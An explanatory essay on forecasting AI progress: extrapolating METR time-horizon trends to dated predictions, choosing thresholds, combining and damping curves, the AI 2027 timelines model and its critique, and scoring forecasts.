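Erdil argues that extrapolating trends in AI abilities works fairly well for tasks that AI systems can already do to some extent and badly for those they cannot do at all. He reproduces a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could do at the time. It contains no programming, mathematics or question answering, so a forecaster who extended its trends would have missed three abilities that had become central by 2025. METR's trend line has the best support for software tasks that a program can check, over the few years for which companies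 have already planned to expand their computing power.

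## Turning fitted curves into a dated forecast

To get a date from a fitted curve, a forecaster needs today's value and a threshold, the value that counts as arrival. On an exponential trend with doubling time $T$, the waiting time is the number of doublings between the two multiplied by $T$:

$$\text{waiting time} = T\,\log_2\frac{\text{threshold}}{\text{current value}}$$

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its 50% time horizon was about 12 hours. A working month of 167 hours is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings. Time horizons would reach that length in 15 months, around May 2027, if they double every four months, or in 27 months, in the spring of 2028, if they double every seven.

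### Choosing the threshold

Most people want to know when AI will be able to do a programmer's job, for instance, rather than when it will reach a 167-hour horizon, so they have to judge which horizon the job requires. The table shows how many months after February 2026 the trend reaches four possible thresholds. In the last column, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

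| Threshold | Doublings from 12 hours | Four-month doublings | Seven-month doublings | Doublings that shorten by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week (40 hours) | 1.7 | 7 | 12 | 7 |
| One month | 3.8 | 15 | 27 | 13 |
| One year | 7.4 | 30 | 52 | 22 |
| 125 years | 14.3 | 57 | 100 | 31 |

For a one-month threshold, increasing the doubling time from four months to seven delays the forecast date by a year. Raising the threshold to one year while keeping the doubling time at four months delays it by slightly more. More past data can narrow the range for the doubling time, but METR's measurements don't show which horizon would let a company replace its programmers.

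The threshold also needs a success rate. In METR's 2025 paper, 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If that ratio holds, requiring 80% reliability at the same task length adds two to two and a half doublings, which delays the forecast date by eight to ten months at the faster rate.

The choice of threshold matters less if growth is superexponential. In the last column, raising the threshold from one month to 125 years delays the forecast date by 18 months, compared with 42 months at a constant four-month doubling time. A forecaster unsure about the threshold can therefore get a precise-looking date by assuming superexponential growth, but the date is only as reliable as that assumption.

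### Combining several curves

A forecaster with several plausible curves can weight them by their errors in hindcasts. A common rule makes each weight inversely proportional to the curve's average squared error. If one curve typically misses by 0.3 in logarithms and another by 0.4, the weights are 64% and 36%.

Estimating these weights takes many independent tests, and a short AI series provides only a few. Equal weights avoid this problem because they require no estimation. They have also done well in the forecasting competitions that Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues have organised since the early 1980s, in which many methods forecast the same hidden data. In the first, which used 1,001 series, averages of several methods were generally more accurate than the methods they combined. In the fourth, held in 2018 with 100,000 series, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations.

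Averaging helps when the methods make different mistakes, which Moore's and Wright's laws rarely do. Combining a straight line with a curve that flattens could help more, but the hindcasts may be too short to show which should get more weight. When curves fit equally well but give dates years apart, as Moss's did, the forecaster has to choose the weights based mainly on a prior view of what drives progress, and should state those weights in the forecast.

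The forecaster should then combine probabilities instead of averaging dates. Suppose someone gives 45% to four-month doublings, 35% to seven-month doublings and 20% to a ceiling below one month. The third curve never reaches the threshold, so the average date does not exist. But the chance of a one-month horizon by the end of 2027 is 45%, and by the end of 2028 it is 80%. (A full calculation would spread each curve's date over its own error range.)

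The combined range has to include the disagreement between curves as well as the uncertainty within each:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within curves} + \text{variance between their central forecasts}$$

The same formula applies to combining forecasts from different people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that individual experts' uncertainty and the disagreement between experts each made up about half of the total variation in forecasts about AI. With an equal split, the standard deviation of the combined forecast is about 40% larger than that of a typical expert's forecast.

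### Damping the trend

The competitions also support reducing a trend's growth as the forecast reaches further ahead. In 1985 Everette Gardner and Eddie McKenzie proposed multiplying the trend by a factor $\phi$, slightly below one, in every future period. If $b$ is the latest growth per period, the forecast for $h$ periods ahead adds

$$b\,(\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)$$

to the current level. On the series from the first competition, this damped trend was more accurate than a straight line, especially at longer horizons, where straight lines tended to overshoot.

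Damping applied to the logarithm of the time horizon, with four-month periods and $\phi$ at 0.9, delays a one-month horizon from 15 months away to 21, and a one-year horizon from 30 months away to 65. The horizon never reaches 125 years, because all the future gains add up to only nine doublings, which would take it to about three years.

Damping is roughly the opposite of assuming that each doubling takes less time than the last, and the forecasting competitions don't show which is right for AI. Most of their series were business and economic statistics, and the forecasts reached only a few years ahead. Damping would have improved forecasts of household solar costs, where the fitted line was too steep, but worsened forecasts of METR's horizons since 2024. A reasonable compromise is to include a damped curve in the combination, with a weight that depends on how likely a slowdown in computing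 power or research is.

### From time horizons to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed attempt to turn METR's trend into a date. In April 2025 it released AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. The accompanying *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. One method extended METR's trend to a threshold for a superhuman coder. The other started from a forecast of when AI would master RE-Bench and added time for the remaining gap between the benchmark and real work.

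The forecasters disagreed about the threshold. Eli Lifland used an 80% horizon of ten years, while Nikola Jurkovic used one and a half months. Those values are 6.3 doublings apart, or more than two years if the horizon doubles every four months.

The project's later model, from December 2025, forecasts an "automated coder". This is an AI that the leading company would keep even if the alternative were losing all its human software engineers. To get a date, the forecaster first chooses the 80% horizon that such a system would need. The model then works out how much effective compute it takes to get there. If the next doubling of the horizon takes an amount $\tau$, measured in factors of ten, then $n$ doublings take

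$$\tau\,(1 + d + d^2 + \dots + d^{n-1}) = \tau\,\frac{1-d^n}{1-d}$$

When $d$ is below 1, each doubling needs a smaller multiple of effective compute than the last. The model then simulates the growth of effective compute many times with different plausible values for the uncertain parameters, producing a range of dates.

### The dispute over superexponential growth

In June 2025 a blogger and computational physicist known as titotal criticised the original model, particularly its superexponential version, in which each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whether AI systems can currently do 15-minute tasks or 15-nanosecond tasks. Titotal also showed that other curves fitted the same data and gave very different dates.

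*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) agrees that many curves fit but defends superexponential growth. Lifland relies partly on METR's argument that an AI able to do every task humans can would have an infinite horizon. He also expects later doublings to be easier because they depend more on skills that carry over from one long project to another. A system mostly needs more specialised knowledge to go from one-minute to two-minute tasks, but to go from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks it mostly needs to be better at planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes.

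Lifland checked the curve by estimating how hard different doublings would be before calculating what his estimates implied. By those estimates, the curve steepened too much at short horizons compared with long ones. He expected substantial steepening to begin only when tasks take weeks or months. He found no better curve that was equally simple, so he kept this one and set the median of $d$ to 0.92.

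He answers the 15-nanosecond example by arguing that a system with a much shorter horizon would also be on a slower part of the curve, so its current doubling time should be longer. That makes the curve consistent, but the date still depends heavily on $d$. If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months with a $d$ of 0.90 and after 62.5 months with a $d$ of 0.92. He concedes that the recent speed-up in METR's data is not strong evidence for the curve, so the choice between these dates, which are about a year apart, rests mostly on conceptual arguments.

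Titotal's other important test was to run the model backwards. It did not reproduce METR's past measurements well. It also implied that AI assistance had once made research slower than having no AI at all, which its authors did not believe. The cause was a programming error in how the model filled in the speed-up between the present, at 1.1 times normal speed, and a superhuman coder, at 8.5 times. The program used the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5 at the halfway point, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1:

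$$1 + \sqrt{0.1 \times 7.5} = 1.87$$

Correcting this error alone delayed the median date by about nine months. All the corrections and improvements, including some suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 in the version that extends METR's trend with Lifland's numbers. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. A single hindcast before publication would probably have exposed the error, because the speed-up fell below 1 when the model was run backwards.

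### How the dates moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, brought the dates forward again.

| | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier median for an automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 median | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Earlier doubling time | 5.5 months | 5.5 months |
| April 2026 doubling time | 4 months | 4.5 months |

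Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In a rough calculation with a starting 80% horizon of one hour, $d = 0.92$ and steady growth in effective compute, the faster doubling time brings the date forward by about a year and the lower threshold by about three months. If every doubling took equally long, the lower threshold would bring it forward by six to nine months.

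Opus 4.6's measured horizon supported a faster doubling time, and Kokotajlo also lowered the threshold because of the model's performance. Using one model for both changes could be justified, since a measured horizon is different from practical usefulness. But if Opus 4.6 was unusually good at METR's tasks, both changes would be too large.

By August, the project had concluded that nobody knew which time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, therefore added two methods. One extrapolates AI company revenue, and the other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. In the simplest version of the uplift method, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates a current uplift of 2, a doubling time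 of five months and a threshold of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

| Current uplift | Months to an uplift of 20 | Months to an uplift of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 44 | 48 |
| 2 | 21 | 25 |
| 4 | 13 | 17 |

The threshold of 32 comes from the full model's median case, and choosing it adds only about four months. The current value is now the larger problem. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the bottom of the range in a METR study, as roughly a lower bound. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at 4 on average. Workers may overestimate how much a tool helps them, and METR thought its own study was biased low. Time horizons are easier to measure, but it is harder to say which horizon would be enough.

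Each forecaster weighted the three methods, and the model mixed the resulting distributions. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because all three methods gave him nearly the same date. That agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measurements would be, because he chose the inputs for all three methods. According to the update, its authors may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift numbers.

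Halstead widened his forecast to allow for possible errors in the model. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he reduced to 60% and 80%. Lifland also moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes, and his experience with the earlier model supports doing so. Its median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, while his overall forecast was 2030, which he now considers closer to right.

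### Grading the scenario

The AI 2027 scenario included enough numbers that its predictions can be checked. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that actual progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, a change that takes 13 months in the scenario would take 20 months.

OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025, less than a fifth of the predicted rise to 85%. The 65% also depends on how the graders combined the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the individual average weights that subject heavily.

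The grade for the 80% time horizon depends on which of the project's curves counts as its prediction. After nearly a year, progress was at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the project's published graph, which contained an error. Readers who judged the forecast from the graph would have concluded that it predicted much faster progress than occurred, although the underlying model had predicted the pace almost exactly.

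The August update raised the overall grade to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase may come from removing the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the large miss on SWE-bench Verified. The graders were also scoring their own work in both rounds, but they published the individual predictions and outcomes, so others can recalculate the grade with different weights.

### Forecasts by judgement

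Another approach is to ask many people what they expect. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI and expected it to advance quickly. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes.

| Measure | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench score | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
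| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey gave people an outdated starting value of $4.7 billion. The OpenAI part of that figure dated from August 2024, and by December the combined figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents who explained their answers expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even tripling the correct starting value gives only $19.2 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth. Some people also predicted a higher average score on RE-Bench than its tasks seem to allow, which a quick calculation could have prevented.

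Extrapolated time horizons can be compared with the forecasts in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), which come from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) and members of the public. The panel expected the best 80% horizon to be about 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, but the best measured value had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May. From there, the horizon would reach 3.4 hours in about two weeks if it doubled every four months, or about four weeks if it doubled every seven.

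The panel's forecast was close to what METR's original trend would have given. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of just over an hour in February, and doubling that every seven months gives a little over three hours by the end of the year. Some panellists may have answered before the May result came out, but a forecast that assumes slow growth from an out-of-date value is easy to improve. Extending the May figure to December gives about 7 hours at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one, before allowing for measurement error.

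Forecasters still need judgement to choose thresholds and to predict events with no past data to extrapolate, such as a government restricting AI development. Where such data exist, a forecaster can start from the extrapolated value and explain any departure from it.

### What a forecast should state

A forecast that others can score might read: "There is a 45% probability that, by 31 December 2027, METR will have published a 50% time horizon of at least 167 hours for an AI system available to any paying customer." This wording specifies which organisation's measurement counts, which success rate applies and whether unreleased systems qualify. The forecast also needs a rule for what happens if METR changes its tasks or stops publishing horizons. Without one, people could argue about whether the forecast had failed or had become impossible to judge.

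The forecaster should publish the starting value and its date, the curve, the years fitted, the threshold and the reason for choosing it, and the weight given to each alternative curve. Readers can then change one number and see how far the date moves. The forecaster should also publish the numbers behind any graph, so that readers can catch a misdrawn curve like AI 2027's.

The conditions of a forecast need to be stated just as carefully. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project clarified that its dates assume progress as fast as technically feasible, without, for example, government intervention to slow it down. Some of its forecasters had already been assuming this, though its documents implied otherwise. If a government did intervene and an automated coder arrived later than forecast, the delay would count against an unconditional forecast but not clearly against a conditional one. A forecaster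 can publish both, along with the probability that the condition holds.

Questions about other people's future opinions need particularly clear wording, because a forecast of what experts will say about AI progress is different from the probability of the progress itself. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the expert panel, revised its report and *Introducing LEAP* after critics pointed out that it had presented one such question incorrectly.

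Probabilities for several dates are more useful than a single median because they show how likely the event is to happen in the distant future and how likely it is never to happen. They also make the forecast easier to score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 45% forecast scores 0.30 if the event happens and 0.20 if it doesn't. Both are close to the 0.25 that always answering 50% would score, so a forecaster needs many such forecasts to show any skill.

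A tally of hits is less informative than a record of forecasts with probabilities, because it doesn't account for how likely each event seemed. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025. Its 48% hit rate would be excellent for events that most people thought unlikely and poor for events that seemed nearly certain. If each prediction had carried a probability, readers could check whether about half of those given 50% came true.
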